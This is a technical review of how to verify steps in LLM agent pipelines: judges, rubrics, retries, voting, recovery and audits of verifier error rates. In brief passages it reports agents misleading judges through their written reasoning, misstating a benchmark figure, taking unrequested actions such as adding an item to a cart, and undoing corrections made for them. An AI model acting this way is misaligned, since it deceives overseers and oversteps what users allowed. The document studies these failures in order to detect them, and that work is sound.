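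These gains don't show how often the verdicts were right, because the verifier also helped with the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier only explained the error and 85.4% when it only suggested a correction, the same as when it did both. All five answering models started between 67% and 81% and finished between 84% and 86%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that stepwise verification works whichever model writes the answers. It could also mean that the verifier's suggestions supplied much of the answer.

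The test conditions also favored the method. The team had removed the 3–14% of questions where they found no supported path to the answer, and the passages always included the necessary evidence. In a smaller test, they removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to request a search when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. This may be the most useful result for a live chain, because a failed groundedness check often means the chain needs another document rather than another attempt.

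### Prompting a judge

Researchers use the term "judge" for a model that gives verdicts from a prompt. Its developer has to choose what input it gets, what standard it applies, how many verdicts to collect and what form they take.

A high detection rate can be meaningless if the verifier lacks the relevant evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk, and four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it read the same text for the corresponding faultless runs, so it must have flagged those just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 faultless runs. The support desk follows a script, so real faults would probably be harder to find.

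Some evidence gets lost before it reaches the judge. Shi and colleagues gave a judge a perfect financial memo, but their software had extracted only the text and tables, not the charts. The judge scored the memo 0.5 out of 1, yet marked the chart items as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them. Adding a model that could read the charts raised the score to 0.98. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, and a gate can treat that answer as a fail.

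The author's reasoning is riskier to include. It can help a judge find the relevant evidence, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead judges into passing failed runs. A judge can instead start from the output and the sources, and treat the reasoning as claims to check.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared open requests for a verdict with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Given an open request, three Claude models passed every correct report but also passed 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding, because the prompt did not mention completeness. The content of the criteria affected strictness far more than their format or the choice of judge.

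Good criteria require knowledge of what matters in the task. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to refine criteria without human labels by having a model rewrite the ones five judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed more with each other on one of three datasets, but their agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of them. Open criticism is still useful because no rubric covers every possible error, but it works better alongside a rubric than in place of one.

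A judge can apply all the criteria in one call or use a separate call for each. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) warns that batching criteria divides the model's attention. Separate calls cost more, especially if the judge must read a long record each time.

Repeated votes from one judge reduce random variation, which can be large. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. But more votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, and adding other judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges, and that its majority vote did little or no better than its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric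 Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may come from debatable human labels, which a larger panel wouldn't fix either.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges agreed most closely with people overall when they scored on a scale from 0 to 5. But a gate has to turn that score into a yes or no, and *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that the same cut-off is stricter with some judges than with others. Yes-or-no questions about specific criteria are therefore a safer default for a gate, while graded scores are better for comparing the quality of acceptable versions.

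### The Universal Verifier

The verifier for browser agents that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, called the Universal Verifier, combines many of these choices:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before seeing the run, and gives each criterion a number of points.
2. It scores the run using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the program keeps the few most relevant for each.
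4. The model extracts evidence from those screenshots and scores the run again. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
5. A separate call looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
6. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, and a score of at least 80% counts as success. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment.

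Rosset and colleagues roughly estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the gain in agreement with people during development. An early version of the verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run in one call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. It also invented requirements. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, if a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, and there is no direct flight, the program removes the price criterion from the total.

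Because the verifier selects evidence for each criterion, it still looks closely at a crucial screenshot from early in a long run. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The method needs many model calls, though, with 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

The fifth step exists because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. In one task, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the shopping cart.

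Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on CUAVerifierBench, their set of human-rated browser runs. These are the error rates for the outcome verdict:

| Verifier (model) | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
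| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The team credits the design for the improvement, but the underlying model also matters a lot. On the 140 runs, giving WebVoyager's judge the newer model reduced false acceptance from 45% to 10%. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed runs. The design's clearest benefit is that, with the same model on those 140 runs, it passes fewer failed runs and rejects fewer successful ones than the earlier judges, though it still rejects almost a third of successful runs.

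The near-zero rate of false acceptance is also less certain than it looks. The published fractions imply that the 140 runs include about 59 failures, so a verifier that accepted none of them could still accept up to about 5% of failed runs in general. The team also used these runs during development. For the 106 runs, the table uses ratings that people gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. The paper claims that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but this doesn't hold for the ratings they gave before seeing the verdict.

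An agent's reported success rate can vary widely with the choice of verifier. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in 62.5% of runs according to the benchmark's own verifier, but in 39.9% according to the newer Universal Verifier. If the benchmark's verifier is too lenient and the Universal Verifier is too strict, the true rate probably lies in between.

The coding agent that rewrote this verifier's prompts from scratch still had the code that runs the steps and a list of the main design principles, so it rediscovered less of the design than its results suggest. When it started from the expert's prompts instead, it made 11 further trials and kept four changes. The most effective change gave the final call the rubric score and required it to name a specific critical fault before failing a run that scored 95% or higher. A later rerun suggested that luck had inflated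 this result. The model often ignored rules in prompts that had grown to about 1,800 lines, so another change made it report which named rules it had checked.

The Universal Verifier works from a record of the run, but a verifier can also look for new evidence. Anthropic recommends checking the database for an order instead of trusting the confirmation page, and *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the computer after the agent has finished.

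### A reviewer that can run the code

OpenAI's code reviewer also gathers evidence, by searching the whole repository and running code to check suspected problems. Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, even before any special training. The deployed version is also trained in code review, so its results don't come from prompting alone.

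Some of the context a reviewer needs isn't in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a developer who renames a notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but other software that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. Teams can now give the reviewer written rules about such dependencies. In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer found 98% of the required rule violations with the written rules and 58.3% without them. The test consisted of violations of known rules, so it shows that the reviewer can apply a standard once someone has written it down. Broad rules tended to cause false alarms, and short rules that named a safe alternative worked better.

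Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, would save two hours if it is, takes 15 minutes to check, and costs another 30 minutes in confusion if it's wrong. Its expected value is 72 − 15 − 12, or 45 minutes. If the bug would cost only ten minutes, the value is −21 minutes, and the reviewer should stay silent. For checks used in training code-writing models, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance, since a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone.

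By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

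These figures suggest that developers find the comments useful, but they aren't error rates. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and nobody reacts to a bug that the reviewer missed. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk with the same title that even experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain, and described at first dismissing a comment that turned out, after an hour's work, to be right.

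According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the software company Datadog ran the reviewer on old code changes that had passed review and later contributed to incidents. The engineers responsible for those incidents said the reviewer's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of them. That is an improvement over the original review, though hindsight may have made the comments seem more persuasive, and nearly four in five of the incidents would probably still have happened.

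## Acting on a verdict: accept, redo, repair or stop

When a verifier passes a step, the chain goes on to the next one. When the verifier rejects a step, the developer can have the chain redo it from scratch, generate several versions and keep the best, revise the failed version, or stop. The best choice depends on the verifier's error rates and on why the step failed.

### What a pass is worth

Let *a* be the share of steps that are correct before any check, *T* the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and *F* the share of wrong steps that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). Of all steps, *aT* are correct and accepted, and (1 − *a*)*F* are wrong and accepted. The precision of acceptance is therefore

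precision = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

Suppose the chain redoes each rejected step until the verifier accepts it, and every attempt has the same chance of being correct. The steps that go forward are then correct as often as the precision. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the original accuracy the verifier gain:

gain = precision − *a*.

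The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by *T*/*F*. If *a* is 0.90, *T* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.30, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 28.5 to 1. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps and 95% of wrong ones leaves the odds unchanged.

| | Accuracy per step | Verifier gain | Success of a 20-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | – | 12% |
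| Redo until accepted, *F* = 0.60 | 93.4% | 3.4 points | 26% |
| Redo until accepted, *F* = 0.30 | 96.6% | 6.6 points | 50% |

Retries add little computation, since a step needs only 1.13 attempts on average with the better verifier. On a hard step that the model gets right half the time, the same verifier has a precision of 76%. This is 26 points better than accepting every version, but about one accepted version in four is still wrong.

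Lu and colleagues paired 12 small open models as solvers and verifiers in all 144 combinations and let each solver try up to ten times per problem. The gain they had calculated from a single round of verdicts predicted the actual improvement well, and more accurately with ten attempts than with three. A developer with some labelled steps can therefore estimate whether a retry loop is worthwhile before building one.

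### Why retries do worse than the formula

The 20-step example assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose the model is always right on four-fifths of steps and right half the time on the rest. Average accuracy is still 90%, and steps that pass on the first attempt are still 96.6% correct. But most of the steps that need a retry are hard ones, so only 84% of retried steps end up correct. Overall accuracy is 95.2%, and the 20-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time instead of 50%.

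In the worst case, the model gets nine in ten steps right on every attempt and the rest wrong on every attempt, perhaps because the pages they need are illegible. Redoing rejected steps then corrects none of them. The verifier rejects 70% of wrong versions, but each new attempt is another chance for one to pass, and after three attempts 66% of the wrong steps have passed. If the chain stopped at the first rejection, only 30% of them would pass, but it would also stop at 5% of the correct steps.

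Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this problem with short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set of tests to see which programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Retrying can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that are correct, so several weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited compute. A proof checker doesn't impose this limit because it doesn't accept wrong proofs.

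They also built a mathematical model of the process, with numbers from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the solver gets these right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers give the following results for tasks that reach each attempt:

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those remaining | Attempt returns a correct program | Attempt returns a wrong program |
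|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

On its third attempt, the loop is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. With unlimited attempts, it would solve 72% of the tasks and return a wrong program for the other 28%. With one attempt, it would solve 56%, get 11% wrong and leave 33% unanswered. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

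Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to that harm in their data from real models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if compute was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Some older models, such as Code Llama, could use many more attempts when the penalty was low, and the researchers couldn't explain why. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's would find these tasks easy. But any solver will eventually reach steps that are hard for it, and retries will concentrate on those.

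### Choosing the best of several attempts

A chain can also generate several versions of a step and keep the one with the highest score. This needs no cut-off score, so a verifier that scores everything too low can still pick the right version. But the chain always keeps one version, even if all of them are wrong.

A pass-or-fail verdict can't rank the versions that pass. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get finer scores from a model without training it. The model rates a candidate on a 20-level scale, and the method averages the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives level 5 a probability of 60% and level 4 a probability of 40%, an ordinary judge outputs 5, while this method gives 4.6. The method then averages the scores over repeated runs and separate criteria.

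In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One run compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. Another compared it with output from an altered copy, and its query failed the final test. An ordinary judge with a five-level scale rated the correct run higher in 12 of 100 evaluations and gave a tie in the other 88. The 20-level weighted score was higher for the correct run in 77 evaluations and for the failed run in 23. With ties broken by coin toss, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so the finer score carried more information. However, it also turned some harmless ties into wrong choices.

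Kwok and colleagues also used the method on single steps. Before each step, an agent proposed several actions, and the verifier chose one. On TauBench, where agents serve simulated customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.7% of tasks with one proposal per step, 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash completed 49.8%, 51.4% and 54.3% with the same numbers of proposals. Three proposals gave most of the gain from nine on TauBench, but only about a third of it on Terminal-Bench. The gains are useful, but the agent has to generate up to nine times as many actions, and the verifier has to score them.

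The same method can choose among whole runs. With five runs per task by GPT-5.5, it raised the success rate on a newer version of Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a bit more than a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, it chose among fixes from three models and solved 78.2% of tasks. The best of the three models solved 76.8% on its own, and a perfect chooser would have solved 84.4%. On about 6% of tasks in each test, the verifier chose an incorrect run when a correct one was available.

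Comparing every pair of candidates takes many more comparisons as the pool grows. Kwok and colleagues run a short first round, then compare each candidate only with the few leaders. With 20 runs per task and three leaders, this reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for a full tournament that used almost three times as many comparisons. However, Cobbe and colleagues found in their early experiments that a larger pool isn't always better.

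### Revising a step on feedback

A revision starts from the failed version, usually with a description of what is wrong. It can save work when most of the step is fine, but it can also break something that was right. If revising repairs a share *r* of wrong steps and breaks a share *b* of correct ones, then revising every step helps only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *ab*.

At 90% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the rate of breakage. If the chain revises only the steps that the verifier rejects, the condition becomes

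(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*)*r* > *a*(1 − *T*)*b*.

With the better verifier from the 20-step example, the repair rate then only has to be about two-thirds of the breakage rate. This is much easier to achieve, which probably helps explain why George and Stuhlmüller's selective revisions worked better than revising every summary.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models can become less accurate when they revise their answers without a reliable verifier. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. On grade-school maths, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may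 have pushed it towards them.

Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used the answer key to stop the loop once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%, but the answer key served as a perfect verifier, which a live chain doesn't have. Another study had put clearer instructions in the request for a revision than in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions to the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. A developer who sees a large gain from revision should check whether the first prompt left something out.

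Finding an error and fixing it are separate skills. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested them separately on written solutions to tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time. Human raters without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its corrections improved the results on all five tasks and did little harm to answers that were already right. A small classifier trained on other tasks found the mistakes better than a large prompted model did, which supports using a separate verifier.

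These models are long out of date, and reasoning models now check much of their work without being prompted to. In their study of verifier gain, Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. When Qwen3 and DeepSeek models verified their own finished solutions, the gain was minimal, while verifiers from other families were more useful. Lu and colleagues suggest that the solvers had already caught most of the errors a second check would find. That seems plausible, but the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and the best current models may behave differently.

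Other recent results suggest that rechecking alone isn't enough. In the *SAFE* experiments, Qwen3-8B became less accurate when it checked its own steps. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating mistakes in maths solutions even when they could see a correct solution. Feedback is most likely to help if it contains something the solver didn't have, such as a failed test or a passage from the source.

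### Recovering from an action that has already run

An agent that has mistakenly changed a customer's account or sent a payment can't fix the mistake just by rewriting its text. It has to undo the damage as well as continue correctly. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how well agents do this, using 129 errors that open models had made on their own while serving simulated customers, calling software functions or using personal apps. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and got a success message, so nothing alerted it to the mistake.

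The researchers restored the exact state just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, with four levels of help. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In tasks with simulated customers, the agent also had to follow the company's policy and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol fixes the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovers completely | All models fix the error | All models recover completely |
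|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best, though it was tested on only the 75 errors from the first two kinds of task. Knowing only where an error was helped models in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, but it barely helped most agents here. An agent that knows which action was wrong still has to work out what the action changed and which tool can reverse it. GPT-6.1-sol was a partial exception, because its complete recoveries in tasks with simulated customers rose with every level of help, from 21% to 34%.

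The low rates partly reflect the choice of errors. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors couldn't be fixed and found no fix for another 57. On the 37 errors from the first two kinds of task that were known to be fixable, the best model with a plan recovered completely 54% of the time. Most continuations started from another model's history, so the results may not show how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

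Fixing the error often didn't complete the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B fixed ten of the errors in customer accounts but never achieved what the customer had asked for. In the personal-app tasks, agents passed the benchmark's own test 84 times, but in 40 of those cases the original error was still there, sometimes leaving a duplicate payment in place. A check on the final result would have accepted all 40. Agents also undid some of their own fixes, including 13 of 84 fixes in the function-calling tasks where they had a plan.

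It is probably safer for the surrounding software to save the state before each risky step and restore it if the verifier rejects the result than to ask the agent to make the repair. Once the state is restored, the agent can redo the step. Dokme and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, but they did test having the software correct the error for the agent. In 20 of 180 runs, the agent undid the correction at least once, so it may also help to remove the rejected action from the history the agent sees.

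Some actions can't be reversed, so only a check before they run can help. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 function-calling runs state by state. In all nine runs where they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, it was at the wrong action itself.

### Voting on each step

A chain can also do without a verifier. It runs the same step several times and takes the answer that comes up most often. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

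1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

At *p* = 0.90 and *k* = 3, voting gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and the 20-step chain succeeds about 97% of the time, compared with 50% from redoing rejected steps. Voting takes an average of 3.7 calls per step. At *p* = 0.50, voting doesn't improve accuracy, while the verifier from that example still raises it to 76%. At *p* = 0.40, voting lowers accuracy to 23%, because the wrong answer usually wins.

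The researchers used voting with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. If about one vote in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate they measured, a chain this long has essentially no chance of success without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer chains would need only slightly more votes per step.

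Several conditions made this possible:

- The prompt contained the whole strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Each call saw only the current position and the previous move.
- The steps were tiny and each had one right answer, so a program could count votes by exact match.
- The correct answer was more likely than any wrong one.
- Errors were mostly independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times.
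- The program threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair them. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to around 10%. With a more forgiving program, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict.

Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve this puzzle, so the experiment tests the method on a convenient case. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many real tasks can be split into such small steps, and have only preliminary results on using models to split them.

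In the filing pipeline, voting would suit extracting the debt figure, since a program can compare numbers. It would protect against random errors but not against a table layout that makes the model read last year's column every time. For the written report, no two versions would match exactly, so another model would have to decide which ones agree, and it would make errors too.

### Choosing a response, and when to stop

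A reasonable order for these decisions is:

1. If the action can't be undone, check it before it runs, and don't run it unless it passes.
2. If the step has a short, exact answer that the model usually gets right, and its errors vary from run to run, vote.
3. If the verifier can point to the fault and supply evidence, revise that part only, then check the step again. If the verifier supplies the right value itself, put it directly into the next step's input.
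4. If the verifier only reports a failure, redo the step from its original inputs. Leave the failed attempt out of the prompt, because models make more mistakes when they can see earlier wrong answers.
5. If several versions could be acceptable and the verifier ranks better than it passes or fails, generate about three and keep the best, as long as it also passes a minimum standard.

If a step fails twice for the same reason, its inputs may contain a false assumption, as in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The chain should then check the earlier steps before retrying the failed one.

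The chain should stop when another attempt is likely to do more harm than good. Let *q* be the chance that the next attempt is correct, *B* the value of a correct step and *C* the harm from a wrong one that passes. If stopping is worth nothing and compute is free, another attempt is worthwhile only if

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*F* / *T*) × (*C* / *B*).

If *T* = 0.95, *F* = 0.30 and a wrong step does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chain should stop once *q* falls below 56%. If the verifier passes 60% of wrong steps (*F* = 0.60), the threshold rises to 72%. It is higher still if each attempt costs money or if the chain can send the step to a person.

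*q* must come from steps that have already been rejected as many times as the current one. In the example with four sure steps and one uncertain one, the first attempt is correct 90% of the time, but a second attempt after one rejection is correct 67% of the time, and a third after two rejections 53%. With the better verifier and the fourfold cost, the chain should therefore make a second attempt but not a third.

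## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

The rules for retrying and stopping depend on *T*, the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong steps that it accepts. A developer can estimate both with an audit, in which people rate a sample of steps that the verifier has already judged.

### Running an audit

1. Fix the verifier's model, prompt, settings and cut-off, and record its verdict on every step from a recent period.
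2. Draw steps at random, including both accepted and rejected ones.
3. Remove the verdicts and shuffle the steps, so that raters can't tell which ones the verifier accepted.
4. Have two people rate each step, and settle their disagreements before anyone looks at the verdicts.
5. Count how many of the wrong steps and how many of the correct steps the verifier accepted, and calculate an interval for each share.

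Hiding the verifier's verdicts from raters matters because seeing them may change the raters' judgments and make the verifier look more accurate, as in Rosset and colleagues' study.

Suppose 10% of steps are wrong. A random audit of 200 steps would contain about 20 wrong steps and 180 correct ones. If the verifier accepted 6 of the 20 wrong steps, the estimated false acceptance rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%. If it accepted 171 of the 180 correct steps, the estimate of *T* is 95%, with an interval of 91% to 97%. The first interval is wide because it is based on only 20 steps. Narrowing it to about 21% to 41% takes 80 wrong steps, which means rating 800 steps in this example, or 4,000 if only 2% of steps are wrong.

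Sampling accepted and rejected steps separately guarantees some of each, but the developer then has to weight the results. Suppose the verifier accepted 8,850 of 10,000 steps, and raters find 5 wrong steps among 150 accepted ones and 30 among 50 rejected ones. Each accepted step in the sample represents 59 steps, and each rejected one represents 23. The weighted estimates are 295 wrong steps accepted and 690 rejected, so *F* is again 30%. Without weighting, it would be 5 of 35, or 14%, which is too low. The interval for *F* is still about 15% to 50%, because it depends mostly on the five accepted errors. A developer who wants to measure false acceptance should therefore have raters spend most of their ratings on accepted steps.

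Raters' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they mark 2% of the 180 correct steps as wrong, about four correct steps are counted as errors, nearly all of which the verifier rightly accepted. The estimate of *F* then rises from 30% to about 40%. Another blind rating of every step marked wrong would remove most of these mistakes, but it wouldn't find errors the first raters missed.

These intervals assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of steps from the same run or attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use when training language models. In one, a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The simplest solution is to draw one step per run.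 A developer who wants several steps per run can calculate the interval by resampling whole runs.

### Planting errors

Most of the steps that people rate in an audit are correct. A developer can get wrong steps more efficiently by altering steps that people have confirmed as correct, and can then count how many of the altered steps the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 60 of 200 planted errors, the interval for *F* is only 24% to 37%. The developer should also run the verifier on the unaltered steps, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

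But that narrow interval applies only to planted errors. These can be easier to spot than natural ones, because an altered figure often contradicts the text around it, while a model's own error usually comes with reasoning that supports it. They can also be harder to spot, because the contractors who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues were trying to fool a model critic, while natural failures are sometimes blatant, such as a missing answer.

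Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, tested a verifier for agents that operate phone apps. The verifier had learned from pairs of good and bad actions, in which the bad actions were made by corrupting correct behaviour. On 1,000 new pairs of the same kind, it preferred the better action 91.5% of the time. The researchers then built 100 pairs in which both actions came from real agents, mostly right after an agent had made a mistake. To decide which action was better, they had twelve agents continue from each one and counted the successes. On these pairs the verifier was right 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

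The second set was harder in general. Five phone agents ranked the actions by how likely they were to take them, and their scores fell from 68–75% to 52–60%. But the verifier's score fell by 39 points and the agents' by at most 23, so learning from planted errors probably explains part of the verifier's drop.

Planted errors are best for comparing two versions of a verifier and for testing whether it catches serious errors that are too rare to appear in an audit. They are a poor basis for estimating a live chain's false acceptance rate. Developers can make planted errors more realistic by copying the kinds of mistakes that audits have found.

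### Recovering the true accuracy

Once a developer knows *T* and *F*, the verifier's verdicts can give an estimate of how many steps are correct. If *a* is the true share of correct steps, the verifier's acceptance rate is

*A* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*,

and therefore

*a* = (*A* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

This correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges.

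With *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.30, an acceptance rate of 88.5% means that 90% of steps are correct, and a rate of 82% means that 80% are correct. The uncorrected rate slightly understates accuracy in the first case and slightly overstates it in the second, so a 10-point drop in accuracy looks like a drop of only 6.5 points. Every difference in accuracy is multiplied by *T* − *F*, which is 0.65 here.

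Uncertainty about *F* carries through to the result. With an acceptance rate of 82%, the accuracy is 84% if *F* is 15% and 70% if *F* is 52%. With an acceptance rate of 88.5%, the same range of *F* gives 92% and 85%. The effect is smaller there because fewer steps are wrong. A full interval also has to allow for uncertainty about *T* and *A*. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

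√[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*w* + *a*²*T*(1 − *T*)/*c*] / (*T* − *F*),

where *n* is the number of steps with a verdict, and *w* and *c* are the numbers of wrong and correct steps that people rated. For 10,000 verdicts with an acceptance rate of 82%, and the audit of 20 wrong and 180 correct steps, the paper's method (which adds a small-sample adjustment) gives an interval of 71% to 86%.

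People could instead rate 200 steps from the new batch and ignore the verifier. If 160 were correct, the interval would be narrower, at 74% to 85%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for when using the verifier is more precise for the same number of ratings. A verifier that is equally good at passing correct steps and rejecting wrong ones has to be right about 89% of the time if 80% of steps are correct, and about 98% of the time if 98% are correct. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest.

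The correction is more useful for later batches, because a developer can apply the same *T* and *F* to next month's verdicts without new ratings, even if the share of correct steps has changed. Another popular method, prediction-powered inference, can't be reused this way. It measures the average gap between human ratings and verdicts and adds that gap to the acceptance rate. In the audit, people passed 90% of steps and the verifier passed 88.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. Adding 1.5 points to next month's 82% gives 83.5%, but the true figure is 80%.

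That method is better when the ratings come from the same batch as the verdicts. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a refined version, PPI++, gave more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes more methods of both types, some that use the judge's error rates and others that treat its verdicts only as a helpful signal.

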